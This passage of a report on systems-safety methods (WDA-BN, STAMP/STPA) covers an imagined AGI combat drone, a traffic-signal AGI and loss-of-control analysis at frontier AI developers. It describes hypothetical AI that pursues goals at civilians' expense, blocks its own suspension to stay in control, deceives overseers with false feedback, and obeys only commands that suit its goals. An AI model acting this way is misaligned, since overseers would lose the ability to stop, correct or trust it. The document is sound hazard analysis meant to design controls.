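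The biggest difference from the bicycle is on the second level, where a bicycle has the physics of turning wheels and an organisation has standards by which people judge it. *Supporting Decision-Making About Patient Mobility in the Intensive Care Unit* asks at this level how anyone would know that the unit was achieving its purposes. An organisation usually has several such standards, and they can conflict. For example, a drone that fires at everything lets few missiles through but harms many civilians.

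Each entry is a node, and each link joins a means on one level to an end on the level above. A link doesn't show whether the means is enough by itself. If lights and bells can each warn drivers of a train, the warning fails only when both fail. If a drone needs both a camera and a map to recognise a hospital, losing either one stops it from doing so. The diagram looks the same in both cases, so the analyst has to know which one applies.

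WDA suits imaginary systems because it doesn't describe particular events or actors. The analyst doesn't need an accident record or work to observe, only an account of what the system is for and what it would contain. This is a limitation when one of the actors is an AGI, because the hierarchy records the purposes people gave the system and has no separate place for goals the AGI might acquire.

The analyst also has to decide where the system ends. *Context and Complexity in Telemedicine Evaluation* modelled a hospital team that controlled some of its resources but not the whole system it worked in. The paper tried several ways of dividing the system before settling on a partial hierarchy for the hospital and a detailed one for the team's own work. A drone squadron similarly controls its aircraft, but probably not the satellites, the rules of engagement or the company that updates the software.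 If the analyst leaves out the software company, the model will have no node for it that the analyst can break.

### Following a failure to the top

WDA-BN is closely related to the approach in *Pathways to Failure?*, an earlier study of railway level crossings by Salmon, Lenne and colleagues. They wanted to predict whole accidents, not just a driver's last mistake. From 2000 to 2009, trains and road vehicles collided 695 times at Australian level crossings, killing 97 people.

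One of their chains starts with money:

1. The operator can't afford proper maintenance, and nobody monitors whether the warning equipment works.
2. The flashing lights fail.
3. The crossing gives drivers no visual warning.
4. The function of alerting road users to a train fails.
5. The function of keeping road users and trains apart fails.
6. A driver who doesn't know a train is coming collides with it, and the crossing has failed in its purpose of letting people across safely.

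The analyst rated this chain as medium in probability and high in criticality. The analyst started at the top, with a function whose failure would mean a collision, and traced the links down to the lights and the budget. In WDA-BN, the analyst can start at any node. The level-crossing procedure is better when people already know which accident they fear, while WDA-BN is more likely to find an outcome nobody had in mind.

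The level-crossing hierarchy had a good factual basis. The team had watched drivers on the road, interviewed road users and train drivers, and held a workshop with engineers, designers and regulators. The evidence that it predicts accidents is weaker. Salmon and colleagues point out that one of their pathways matches the 2007 crash at Kerang, Victoria, in which a truck driver, apparently unaware of an approaching passenger train, collided with it and 11 passengers died. But some of the researchers had already published an analysis of that crash, and a single analyst identified all the pathways. They recommended making predictions for a system and then comparing them with the accidents that happen there.

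They also suggest that an analyst can find most of a system's failure pathways in advance if the hierarchy is exhaustive. An engineer can inspect a level crossing for equipment missing from the hierarchy, but can't do the same for an aircraft that nobody has built.

The level-crossing team noted that harm can come from a function that fails, but also from unexpected behaviour when a function succeeds, a point that bears directly on AGI. Their examples all concern failure, but in the drone studies the main concern became harm from functions that succeed.

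### Three papers about one imagined system

The team presented its first drone analysis, *It's risk, Jim, but not as we know it* (Salmon, McLean and colleagues, 2022), in Atlanta in October 2022. They used WDA-BN alone and concluded that the most critical risks come from an AGI that pursues its goals at the expense of the system's other values, or that becomes "super-intelligent" so that people can no longer manage it, rather than from poor performance.

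Six months later, *Summoning the demon?* (Read, Salmon and colleagues, 2023), presented at a conference in Kenilworth, England, described a three-method analysis of an AGI-based combat drone. It reached the same conclusion in almost the same words. The full journal study, *When tomorrow comes* (Salmon, McLean and colleagues, 2024), combined WDA-BN with EAST-BL, the broken-links method that the team also used on MILTON, and sorted the risks into five categories.

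The main finding therefore held when other methods were added, but the same eight people wrote all three papers, so the agreement is mostly evidence that the team was consistent. Four of them worked at the University of the Sunshine Coast and the others at the universities of Melbourne, Birmingham and Southampton and at WorkSafe Victoria, a workplace safety regulator. Several had experience of defence research, but none listed an affiliation with an air force, an aircraft manufacturer or an AI developer in the conference papers.

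The 2022 paper reached its main finding using only WDA-BN. EAST-BL could add detail about communication failures. Suppose a commander cancels an attack but the cancellation never reaches the Executor. An analyst using EAST-BL would find this failure by breaking the link between them, and would immediately know who had failed to tell whom. In WDA-BN, the same event would appear as the failure of a function such as "keep people in charge of the use of force", which has many possible causes.

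The advantage is reversed if the Executor receives every message but still attacks a target beside a school. Every link works in this case, so the analyst wouldn't find the failure by following EAST-BL's rule of breaking links. A hierarchy with "few civilians come to harm" on its second level does include the criterion that wasn't met.

The two methods may also miss the same things. In the road study, McLean and colleagues used MILTON's hierarchy as a basis for its EAST networks, so anything they left out of the hierarchy could easily be missing from the networks too. The same would apply to the Executor if they analysed it in the same order. A later section covers the evidence on whether using several methods finds more than using one.

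Real combat drones are much narrower than the Executor. OECD's *US Air Force Tests AI-Enabled Drone in Live Missile Launch* (2026) describes a test in California in which an AI-enabled YFQ-44A found and targeted a digital threat by itself, then launched an AIM-120 missile under human supervision. A person controlled the decision to fire. The Executor is meant to explore what happens as machines take over more of that work.

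### Five categories of risk

The names of the five categories in Salmon and colleagues' 2024 study suggest the meanings below. The examples are invented.

| Category | Meaning | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Sub-optimal performance | The system does its job badly | In heavy rain, the Executor mistakes a bus for a missile launcher |
| Goal alignment | The AGI pursues its goals at the expense of other things people value | It destroys a launcher by bombing the power station next to it, and a hospital loses electricity |
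| Super-intelligence | The AGI becomes too capable for people to manage | It plans campaigns that no officer can follow well enough to approve or reject |
| Over-control | One side controls the other too tightly | Officers must approve every manoeuvre, so the aircraft arrives too late |
| Enfeeblement | People lose abilities because they rely on the AGI | After ten years, no one in the air force can plan an air defence without it |

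"Over-control" could also mean the reverse of the example, with the AGI controlling people too tightly, perhaps by grounding every crewed aircraft because human pilots complicate its plans. A designer needs to tell the two apart, because loosening the officers' control over the AGI would help in the example but make the reverse problem worse.

Events can also be hard to categorize. If the Executor bombs a hospital, the camera may have failed to show the red cross on the roof, which would be poor performance. Or the Executor may have seen the cross and given it too little weight, which would be a problem of goal alignment. An analyst who breaks the node "few civilians come to harm" identifies the same event in both cases, and has to imagine a cause before classifying it. Counts of risks by category would therefore partly reflect which causes the analyst thought of.

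The group's earlier literature review, by McLean and colleagues, had found six categories of risk, including unsafe goals and an AGI removing itself from its owners' control. These two are close to goal alignment and super-intelligence in the drone analysis. Sub-optimal performance, over-control and enfeeblement have no close counterpart among the six. The drone analysis therefore added most on less dramatic risks, in which a machine works badly, people manage it badly or they come to depend on it.

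Deliberate misuse doesn't have its own category, although OECD's incident monitor classed the California test as a hazard partly because someone could misuse such a drone. If a government ordered the Executor to attack peaceful protesters and it obeyed efficiently, it would be performing well, following its owners' goals and staying under their control. One could call this a failure of alignment with the public's values, but "goal alignment" would then cover both a machine that departs from its owners' wishes and one that obeys their harmful orders.

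### How new are goal alignment and super-intelligence?

Salmon and colleagues say that the existing design processes armed forces use to specify, test, accept and maintain equipment can deal with most of the sub-optimal performance risks. But they describe goal alignment and super-intelligence as risks that conventional safety management systems have not encountered.

This claim is too strong for goal alignment. Safety researchers have long studied organisations that pursue one goal at the expense of another. The level-crossing paper itself draws on a 1997 account by Rasmussen, in which pressures to save money and limit workload gradually push a system across the boundary of safe operation. The Royal Navy's exercise with Hawk jets, described in the previous section, involved a similar conflict, because flying higher protected the pilots but gave the ship's crew worse practice.

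In an ordinary organisation, people make trade-offs between conflicting goals, usually over months or years, which gives a colleague, a union or an inspector time to object. The Executor could make such a trade-off during a flight, with a plan that nobody had reviewed. Safety managers have experience with conflicts between goals, but much less with a machine that resolves them in ways its designers didn't foresee.

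The claim is more convincing for super-intelligence. Safety managers have never encountered a super-intelligent machine, and they also lack a good way of dealing with one. An inspector has to understand a system well enough to recognise a dangerous state, and an operator has to be able to stop it. Automated plants that react faster than their operators can follow are a partial precedent, but engineers can at least study a plant's design afterwards and explain what it did. They could not do this for the Executor if it were beyond anyone's understanding.

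The reassuring half of the claim, about sub-optimal performance, is also open to some doubt. Acceptance tests show how a drone behaves on the day of the test, but the Australian Research Council project's web page describes AGI systems as able to learn, adapt and improve themselves. An air force that tests such a system in March can't be sure it will behave the same way in September, so even dealing with an error like mistaking a bus for a launcher may require more than the usual process.

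### When the drone does its job well

The finding that the worst dangers come from capable pursuit of a goal is easier to judge with numbers. Suppose the Executor's designers score each plan like this:

score = 10 × launchers destroyed − civilian buildings damaged

The Executor compares two plans. Plan A destroys five launchers and damages three civilian buildings, for a score of 50 − 3 = 47. Plan B destroys four launchers and damages nothing else, for a score of 40. It chooses Plan A, though its commander would have given up the fifth launcher to spare the buildings. Then the designers improve its planning, and it finds Plan C, which destroys eight launchers and damages 25 buildings, for a score of 80 − 25 = 55. It now chooses Plan C.

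The drone's better planning made the result worse, even though nothing had broken. A less capable drone that had generated only Plan B would have done what the commander wanted. This is the core of the argument that performance isn't the main problem. Making a drone more capable can stop it from missing its target, but it also makes a badly chosen goal more dangerous.

However, the argument doesn't show that poor performance is always the lesser danger. An armed drone that mistook another country's airliner for a bomber could start a war. Which risk is more serious depends on what the drone is allowed to do, how often each kind of failure occurs and whether people can intervene in time. There are no records of how often AGI drones fail, so any ranking of the risks has to rely on judgement.

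The second level of the hierarchy probably explains how a method built on failure could produce a finding about success. When analysts break "few civilians come to harm" and ask how this could happen with all the equipment working, they can see "few missiles get through" on the same level and imagine the AGI sacrificing the first to achieve the second. An ordinary list of components would be unlikely to prompt that thought. But the hierarchy only shows that the two values exist, and the idea that an AGI would sacrifice one of them comes from the analysts.

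Salmon, Carden and Hancock made the same argument in a January 2019 essay for The Conversation, before Salmon and Carden co-wrote the drone studies. The analysis can help identify where in a weapon system such a danger could do harm, but it isn't independent evidence that an AGI would behave this way.

### Controls on developers, inside the AGI and around it

Salmon and colleagues end their 2024 study by calling for work on controls for the four categories that they don't expect existing processes to handle. They propose controls on the AGI's developers, within the AGI itself and in the sociotechnical system around it. Salmon, Carden and Hancock had proposed the same three kinds in 2019, before the drone analysis supplied a list of risks to test them against.

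Controls on developers are the least specified. According to the Australian Research Council project's page, they should ensure that designers and developers create safe systems, but this is an aim and doesn't specify how to achieve it. For the Executor, a defence ministry might refuse to buy any AGI that an outside team hadn't tested, or make a named executive legally responsible for each software release. Both rules would need more detail. For the first, the ministry would have to decide what the testers may see and what result would stop the purchase.

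The project's page suggests building "common sense", morals, operating procedures and decision rules into the AGI. Engineers could act on some of these much more easily than others. A decision rule can be precise enough to test. For example, if the Executor had to reject any plan that damages a civilian building, it would choose Plan B, and testers could confirm this in a simulator. "Common sense" can't be tested until someone defines what the machine should do in particular cases. But even a precise rule protects only what its writers remembered to include. This one would not stop the Executor from cutting off a hospital's electricity by destroying a military power station.

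Members of the group disagree about how much this approach can achieve. When the ten HFE researchers gave their views on AGI in 2023, McLean suggested setting minimum and maximum priorities for each goal, or writing algorithms to balance conflicting goals. Chris Baber of the University of Birmingham, who also co-wrote the drone studies, thought the values level of cognitive work analysis could help capture what matters in a particular field. But he doubted that human values are clear and consistent enough to turn into numbers for a machine to maximise, and warned of an arms race in which people and the AGI keep countering each other's definitions. Hancock, who didn't take part in the drone studies, expected an AGI to resist any limits placed on it and most likely overcome them.

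The controls in the surrounding system are the most familiar. The project's page lists regulation, codes of practice, standard operating procedures, monitoring and maintenance systems, and infrastructure. In 2023, Salmon added testing and certification, staff training, supervisory arrangements and emergency procedures. Aviation already has versions of all of these, so a regulator would have models to copy, but the details would still have to be worked out for an AGI. To monitor the Executor, for example, someone would have to decide which measurements would reveal a dangerous change, who watches them, and how that person could ground the aircraft if the Executor had reasons to keep flying.

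A control that reduces one of the five risks can also increase another. Requiring human approval for every missile launch, as in the California test, would let an officer reject Plan C, but it would also slow the aircraft's response, which is over-control if the city comes under heavy attack. An officer who approves two hundred sensible requests in a row may also become less able to spot a bad one, which is a form of enfeeblement. Designers would have to choose the controls as a set and then repeat the analysis with them included, much as Salmon, Carden and Hancock recommended in 2019.

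The project aimed to design and test controls of each kind within three years and to publish guidelines for using them. Its funding term ended in December 2023, and the 2024 drone study still describes developing controls for everything beyond ordinary performance as future work.

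## STAMP and STPA: safety as a problem of control

Salmon and colleagues ended their drone study by calling for controls that nobody had yet designed. In *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (2004), Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, proposed the Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes (STAMP), a theory that accidents come from inadequate control of a system's behaviour. A control is anything that keeps behaviour within safe limits, which can include a pressure valve, a training course or a law. Analysts use System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method based on STAMP, to find hazards in advance.

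### Accidents with no broken part

One of Leveson's examples is a chemical reactor in England. A computer controlled the flow of catalyst into the reactor and of cooling water to its condenser. The programmers had been told that if anything in the plant went wrong, the computer should leave every control as it was and sound an alarm. When the computer received a signal that a gearbox was low on oil, it did so. It had just added catalyst and had only begun to increase the cooling water. The water flow stayed low, the reactor overheated, and its contents escaped into the air through the relief valve.

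The computer, the software and the valve all did what their designers intended. A more reliable computer would also have frozen the controls. *An STPA Primer* (2013) calls this a component interaction accident, as opposed to a component failure accident, and notes that perfectly reliable software can be unsafe if its requirements are wrong.

The plant lacked a safety constraint, a condition that the system must always satisfy. In Leveson's statement of it, water must be flowing to the condenser whenever catalyst starts to enter the reactor. The software must therefore always open the water valve before the catalyst valve.

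Constraints can also be missing much further from the machinery. *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (Leveson, 2026) describes the 2014 explosion at Shell's Moerdijk plant in the Netherlands. During a restart, liquid ethylbenzene reacted with catalyst pellets and produced gas. An automatic system closed to keep liquid out of the flare, which burns off waste gas, but this also trapped the gas. The pressure rose until the reactor exploded. The safety devices had worked as designed. Everyone at the plant believed the reaction was impossible, because tests had once shown the catalyst was safe with ethylbenzene. The catalyst's composition had since changed, and nobody had repeated the tests.

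Leveson therefore defines risk by how well the controls can enforce the safety constraints, rather than by how likely and how harmful failures are. This suits AGI, which has no failure records, but makes priorities harder to set. The STPA handbook by Leveson and Thomas (2018) suggests ranking findings by the losses they could lead to, but a road authority that has fifty findings that could all lead to deaths, and can afford to fix only five, would need another way to choose.

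### Controllers, feedback and process models

In STAMP, a controller sends control actions to whatever it controls and receives feedback about the result. Leveson takes four conditions for control from the cybernetics researcher W. Ross Ashby. The controller must have a goal, be able to affect the system, have a model of it, and be able to find out its state.

A thermostat meets all four. It has a target of 20°C, a switch for the boiler, a simple rule connecting the boiler to the temperature, and a thermometer. The rule and the latest reading make up its process model, which is its representation of what it controls. In direct sunlight, the thermostat may register 24°C and leave the heating off while the rest of the room is at 16°C. The thermometer is accurate and the rule is sensible, but the process model has the wrong temperature for the room.

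The same kind of error probably destroyed the Mars Polar Lander. Its software was supposed to shut down the descent engines as soon as the spacecraft landed. When the legs unfolded, their sensors produced a false signal that the software treated as a landing, so it shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface. Engineers knew that the legs could produce such signals, but the software requirements didn't include them.

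Process models fill a gap in EAST-BL, which considers only missing information. In STAMP, a controller can also go wrong because feedback is false or late, or because it misinterprets correct feedback. If MILTON sent its controllers false crash figures, an analyst using STAMP could record the problem as false feedback.

Larger systems have many control loops, which analysts arrange in a hierarchy. Air traffic controllers direct pilots, pilots direct the aircraft's automation, and the automation moves the flaps and brakes. The automation is both a controller and something the pilots control. Companies, regulators and legislatures are at the higher levels. Laws, procedures and commands pass down the hierarchy, while measurements, audits and accident reports pass up. Leveson draws one hierarchy for developing a system and another for operating it.

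A line from one box to another means only that somebody has created a way to send a command. Leveson and Thomas stress that the recipient may not obey, and that an analyst should consider cases where it doesn't. The diagram can therefore include an AGI that ignores instructions. However, *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) raises the possibility that nobody could build an effective control structure for an AGI, an objection discussed in a later section.

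Problems are also common where two controllers share responsibility. Leveson cites a study of the steel industry in which 67% of technical incidents with material damage happened in areas where groups worked together, although these areas were a small part of the total. At one plant, a signal between the blast furnace and transport departments stayed broken because each department was waiting for the other to repair it.

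### The four steps of STPA

*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) notes that engineers use STPA widely in aviation, defence and the car industry, and that researchers have recently begun to apply it to frontier AI systems. The next section describes that recent work. Leveson and Thomas explain the method using the example of an aircraft's brakes.

1. **Define losses and hazards.** A loss is anything that the people with a stake in the system find unacceptable, such as a death or a wrecked aircraft. A hazard is a state of the system that will lead to a loss in the worst conditions, such as an aircraft coming too close to other objects on the ground. Reversing the hazard gives the constraint that the aircraft must keep a safe distance. "Brake failure" doesn't belong on the list because it is only one possible cause.
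2. **Draw the control structure.** The analyst draws the controllers, their control actions and their feedback, starting with a few broad boxes and adding detail later.
3. **Find unsafe control actions.** For each control action, the analyst looks for circumstances in which it would lead to a hazard. An automatic brake controller that applies the brakes during a normal takeoff is one example.
4. **Find the scenarios that cause them.** The analyst works out why the controller would behave that way, and also why a safe command might not have its intended effect.

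In the third step, a control action can be unsafe in four ways:

- The controller doesn't give it when the system needs it.
- The controller gives it when it is harmful.
- The controller gives it too early, too late or in the wrong order.
- The controller stops it too soon or keeps it up too long.

Leveson and Thomas call these four types "provably complete". The claim is plausible, since a command is either absent or present, and one that is present can be wrong in itself, in its timing or in its duration. But the analyst's list can still be incomplete, because the analyst has to think of the situations in which a command is dangerous, such as braking during takeoff.

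In the fourth step, the analyst often finds odd combinations of events. Suppose the automatic controller doesn't brake after landing. One explanation is that the anti-skid function briefly stopped the wheels, so the sensors correctly reported a wheel speed of zero and the controller's process model recorded the aircraft as parked. Another is that the controller sent the right command, but the runway was wet and the aircraft kept sliding. For security, the analyst also considers how an adversary could cause each scenario, perhaps by sending a false wheel speed.

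The evidence that STPA finds more than older methods is promising but thin. In 2018, Leveson and Thomas reported that in every comparison to date, STPA had found all the scenarios that traditional methods found, and many others. Leveson was more cautious in 2026, writing that there were very few scientific comparisons with the process industry's usual method, the hazard and operability study (HAZOP), and that the published ones had weaknesses. In a HAZOP, a team considers deviations such as "no flow" in each part of a plant.

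The comparison that Leveson considers the best involved a fertiliser plant. A HAZOP team produced 436 actions before the plant opened but missed a requirement to cut off a valve, which contributed to a later hydrogen fire. An STPA team that didn't know about the fire identified the problem with less than half the people and time. This is a good test because a real accident had revealed a hazard that the analysis should find. However, it covers only one plant, and the STPA team could ask others about the system. The answers had to come from material that existed before the plant opened, but they could still have included unintended hints.

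### Suspending an AGI that runs the traffic signals

Suppose a road authority lets an AGI run a city's traffic signals. All the numbers in this example are invented. One set of signals is at the bottom of a motorway exit ramp. If the AGI keeps the ramp at red at a busy time, the ramp fills in 40 seconds, and stopped cars back up into a motorway lane where others are travelling at 100 km/h. Operators can suspend the AGI, which switches the signals to fixed timings, but their screens update only every 60 seconds.

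The loss is death or injury, and the hazard is cars standing in a motorway lane. The constraint is that the queue must never reach the motorway. In the control structure, the operators are above the AGI, which is above the signals and the traffic. The operators' control action is to suspend the AGI, and they get feedback from the screen. The AGI's control actions are to turn the lights red or green, and it gets feedback from road sensors every second.

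For each type of unsafe control action, the table gives one example in which the AGI is being controlled, then one in which it is the controller.

| Type | Operators control the AGI | AGI controls the signals |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | They leave the AGI in control while it lets the ramp fill | It doesn't give the ramp a green light as the queue nears the motorway |
| Given when harmful | They suspend the AGI while it is clearing a queue that fixed timings would let grow | It gives the ramp a green light while pedestrians are crossing at the bottom |
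| Wrongly timed or ordered | They suspend the AGI 50 seconds after the ramp starts to fill | It turns the ramp green before it turns the cross street red |
| Stopped too soon or kept up too long | They end the suspension before the ramp has cleared | It ends the green light after 5 seconds when the queue needs 25 |

The ramp could start to fill at any moment between two updates of the operators' screen. If every moment is equally likely, the chance of an update within the next 40 seconds is 40/60, or two in three. The other third of the time, the queue reaches the motorway before the operators have seen any sign of it.

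The operators also need time to respond. If they take 15 seconds to decide and the signals take 5 seconds to change, the update has to arrive within the first 20 seconds. The chance of that is 20/60, or one in three.

Even this is optimistic, because an early update would show a short queue that looked like any other. Suppose the operators can't recognise the danger until the ramp is half full, after 20 seconds. The update would then have to arrive at exactly 20 seconds, because a later one would leave them too little time to respond. A continuously updated screen would barely help, because they would finish responding just as the queue reached the motorway.

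The authority's suspend button therefore almost never prevents this hazard. The operators have a goal and a way to affect the system, but they can't find out its state in time. Leveson cites the principle that no control system performs better than its measuring channel, and says a common way to deal with delays is to move control to a lower level that gets information sooner. Here, a simple device on the ramp could order a green light when the queue was halfway up, and the light would change once the cross street and any pedestrians had safely stopped. If that took 5 seconds, the ramp would start to clear after 25 seconds, with 15 to spare.

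Alternatively, the authority could require the AGI to submit each new signal plan 90 seconds before using it. In the worst case the operators would see the plan after 60 seconds and need another 20 to respond, for a total of 80. But they would have to recognise from the plan that it would block the ramp, and the AGI would respond more slowly to a crash.

STPA doesn't require these probabilities. It is a worst-case method, so a late suspension goes on the list if it could happen even once. The arithmetic helps in choosing a remedy. Here it shows that the authority shouldn't spend its money on faster screens.

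The operators might also press the button in time, but nothing happens. If the command has to pass through the AGI's software, a fault there could block it, or the AGI could block it if it had a reason to stay in control. A switch between the AGI and the signals would avoid this.

When the AGI is the controller, its sensors report every second, so the analyst can't use the 60-second delay to explain why it would leave the ramp at red. One possibility is a wrong process model. If the sensors count cars as they pass, a stationary queue produces a count of zero, the same count as an empty ramp. The authority could fix this with sensors that detect stationary cars.

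The process model could also be right and the decision rule wrong. Suppose the designers set the AGI to minimise total waiting time, and there are 12 cars on the ramp and 60 on the cross street. The AGI has an accurate count of the ramp queue but still keeps it waiting. Better sensors wouldn't change this decision. The designers would have to add a rule that keeping the motorway clear takes priority over saving time. This is the goal alignment problem that the Executor posed.

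A full STPA covers both the operators and the AGI because the analyst examines every controller in the structure. If an authority analysed only the operators, it might improve its supervision but never discover why the AGI kept blocking the ramp. An analysis of the AGI alone might lead the authority to assume that the operators could step in. Examining the two control loops together also reveals a hazard in the handover. If the operators suspend the AGI for five minutes and nobody tells it that fixed timings ran in the meantime, it may resume with outdated information about the queues.

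STPA prompts the analyst to consider a flawed decision rule but, like EAST-BL and WDA-BN, doesn't supply the AGI's motives.

### A control structure for new technology on Australian roads

In *Managing the risks associated with technological disruption in the road transport system*, Read, McLean and colleagues (2024) drew a STAMP control structure for real roads to find out whether Australia's existing laws, agencies and reporting arrangements could manage technologies that are the first of their kind. They didn't model an AGI, and they didn't go on to identify STPA's unsafe control actions.

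The seven researchers, all of whom had also worked on the group's AGI studies, drafted the structure in three two-hour workshops by expanding an earlier model of road safety in one Australian state. Ten outside experts then reviewed the draft in a two-hour online workshop, whereas MILTON's networks had no outside review. The experts came from government, universities, technology developers, consulting firms and industry bodies, and had spent an average of 18.5 years in other road transport roles before their current ones. The researchers gave them two concrete examples to consider: highly automated vehicles, and cameras that use AI to catch drivers using phones. Two of the experts also sent written comments on the revised version.

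The finished structure has 13 international actors at the top, such as standards bodies and foreign car makers. Below them are two sides, one for designing and building technology and one for operating it, each with five levels. The numbers in the table are counts of actors, and many actors appear on both sides.

| Level | Design and construction | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Parliaments and legislatures | 10 | 11 |
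| 2. Government agencies, industry associations, user groups, courts and universities | 28 | 33 |
| 3. Operational delivery and management | 19 | 25 |
| 4. Project management (design) or local management and supervision (operations) | 11 | 17 |
| 5. The work itself | Design, construction and testing | Vehicles, road users and their surroundings |

The second level has the most members on both sides. Read and colleagues warn that a large protective structure can still work badly if its members have poor information or conflicting goals. Australia's constitution adds to the difficulty because states and territories make road safety law, but the federal government makes communications law, so a system that lets cars exchange wireless messages falls under both. Leveson expects coordination to fail in areas of shared responsibility like this one.

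The researchers looked for gaps in three ways. They reviewed comments from the workshops, where experts often mentioned gaps without being asked. They compared the structure with published structures for civil aviation, a military missile simulation, rail and construction. They also drew on their own knowledge of road safety.

As of 2023, they found these gaps in control:

- Road transport had no safety regulator independent of government. Australia planned a regulator for automated vehicles already in service, but it would probably have little influence on their design.
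- Nobody had to pass on the risks that remained after design. A manufacturer could discover that its cars recognised objects poorly in certain weather without having to tell governments, dealers or buyers.
- The national transport safety investigator could independently investigate aviation, rail and maritime accidents, but not road crashes.
- No law restricted imports of portable devices designed to escape detection by phone cameras.
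- Driver licensing didn't cover the skills needed to use an automated vehicle.

The gaps in feedback were less obvious. Governments had no data on whether the workforce knew enough about AI to design and build these technologies safely. Nobody monitored how people got around or modified a technology after its introduction, for instance by texting from a smartwatch to avoid the phone cameras. Governments also couldn't track how ordinary behaviour changed over time. Cyclists might learn that automated cars always stop for them, start pulling out in front of those cars, and one day mistake a human-driven car for an automated one. The car, the driver and the cyclist could all be behaving normally, and governments would see the change in crash records only after people had been hurt.

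Some of these gaps would matter for the AGI at the motorway ramp. If its developer knew that the sensors missed stationary cars, nothing in the 2023 structure would have required the developer to tell the road authority. If cars then collided at the top of the ramp, no independent national body would have had the power to investigate.

Delay is a problem at these higher levels too. Leveson notes that standards can take years to develop, and Read and colleagues warn that controls can be out of date before governments have fully implemented them. If a standard takes three years and a developer updates its AGI every month, the AGI will have changed 36 times by the time the standard takes effect.

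The list of gaps is more practical than the group's lists of AGI risks, because each entry names something a government could create. The list doesn't show how much safer these additions would make the roads. Comparing roads with aviation or rail can reveal only controls that those industries already have, and an AGI may well require controls that no industry has needed before. The team's own knowledge could help identify some of these, although the control structure would then have contributed less to the findings.

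Read and colleagues also acknowledge criticisms of the approach. Gavan Lintern and Peter Kugler have argued that STAMP's hierarchy can encourage micromanagement and a habit of waiting for feedback before dealing with a problem. STPA can produce unwieldy results, and it doesn't explicitly identify risks that arise when several failures interact. Although the method was designed around interactions, the analyst usually starts from one unsafe control action at a time. At the ramp, STPA would readily list a late suspension and a faulty sensor separately, but the analyst would have to decide to examine what happens when both occur together.

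## Systems hazard analysis at today's AI developers

In 2025 and 2026, several teams outside the Sunshine Coast group applied system safety methods to existing AI. The analysts of MILTON and the Executor had to invent the systems they studied. But AI companies now use their own models as agents that write software, and they publish enough about how they supervise those agents for an outsider to sketch the control structure. Most of the teams' work concerns loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system.

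### A list of prompts for STPA

STPA's fourth step requires the analyst to think of the causes of unsafe behaviour. In *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (December 2025), Steve Barrett and four colleagues tried to identify some of these causes for systems that contain AI.

They chose the simplest arrangement, in which people oversee a working system that contains an AI. They examined the control loop one part at a time and listed ways the AI could cause people to lose control. The resulting table has about two dozen rows, each linking a failure of control to a characteristic of AI. These four examples paraphrase their scenarios.

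| Part of the loop | How control could fail | Characteristic of the AI |
|---|---|---|
| The overseers' decision rules | They know they should take the AI offline but don't, because their organisation depends on it | High value |
| The overseers' process model | They believe the AI pursues the intended goal, but its training rewarded something slightly different | Misaligned objectives |
| The system that contains the AI | The AI obeys only the commands that don't interfere with its own goals | Agency |
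| Feedback | The AI gives its overseers inaccurate information | Deception |

An analyst carries out STPA as usual and uses the table at the fourth step. Suppose the operators at the motorway ramp suspend the traffic AGI too late. The analyst would use the first row to ask whether the operators hesitated because the city could no longer manage its traffic without the AGI, and the last row to check whether the AGI had reported a shorter queue than the real one. A policymaker can instead start with a characteristic in the table, such as deception, and trace the hazards it could cause.

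This partly fills a gap in the methods described so far, none of which supplies an AI's motives. But the motives in the table come from the existing literature on AI safety, so the table helps analysts remember dangers that somebody has already described and won't produce new ones.

In one odd scenario, the AI refuses a command because it can see, though its overseers can't, that obeying would cause the hazard they want to avoid. The refusal prevents an accident, but it also means the overseers have lost control. The analyst then has to decide whether to make the AI more obedient or the overseers better informed.

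Barrett and colleagues tested the table on an imagined intelligence agency that uses an AI agent to look for bomb threats in chat messages. Staff check samples of the messages the agent flags and the ones it ignores. The prompts led to scenarios such as staff miscalculating the agent's error rate and then making unnecessary fixes, or adding a keyword that unexpectedly makes the agent flag far too many messages. The team found the table easy to use, but they had written it themselves. Nobody analysed the same agency without the table, so the test can't show how many of the scenarios would have been missed without the prompts. They also cite Simon Mylius (2025), who applied STPA to an AI coding agent and found that STPA can identify causes that unstructured analysis may miss.

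Their table covers one system in everyday operation. It leaves out groups of AI agents, AI that modifies its own training, and the managers and regulators above the immediate overseers.

### A coding agent at a generic company

The most detailed study of a present-day developer does include some of those managers. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham, Walpole and Kryś, 2026) examines what could go wrong when a frontier AI company, one that builds the most capable models, lets its own model write and change the company's software. The paper counts control as lost when staff can no longer limit, check, undo or stop the model's changes in time to prevent serious harm.

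The company is a composite that the four researchers assembled from documents published by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and from the laws that apply to those developers. They gave it sensible safeguards and then looked for the risks that remained. The safeguards included automated monitoring of the agent, human review of its code, restricted environments for it to work in, and a way for employees to report worrying behaviour.

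They applied three systems methods, one to the company's published rules, one to its control loops and one to its daily routine. They considered estimating the risk in numbers but decided against it, because catastrophic loss of control has never happened, which leaves no frequency to start from, and there is no accepted way to divide the path to it into steps.

A composite company can hide gaps that exist at the real ones. If only one of three companies names the person responsible for a safeguard, the composite still has someone responsible, so a real company could have more gaps than the study found.

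### Responsibilities that outsiders can't check

The first method, Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis (STECA), comes from a 2015 thesis by C. H. Fleming at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Engineers can use it before a system exists, when they have only a document describing who will control what. The analyst lists every control action in the document and checks that each has a controller and a source of feedback. The analyst also checks that somebody is responsible for each safety duty and that controllers who share work coordinate it, and records anything missing as a finding.

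Frontier developers don't publish this kind of document, so Carlucci and colleagues wrote one from public sources. It describes 15 controllers: five AI systems (mostly monitors and code reviewers), four automated security mechanisms and six human roles. They recorded 21 control relationships and found about 50 points that were incomplete or inconsistent.

The public documents are fairly detailed about the machinery of monitoring and much vaguer about who is in charge of it. Four control actions have no named controller:

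- deciding which sensitive resources the model may use, as its work expands
- assessing catastrophic risk from internal use, and summarising it every quarter
- pausing or restricting a model that staff no longer trust
- reporting safety incidents to the regulator

California's SB 53, a law on frontier AI, requires risk assessments, quarterly summaries and incident reports, so an outsider might expect to find out who prepares them.

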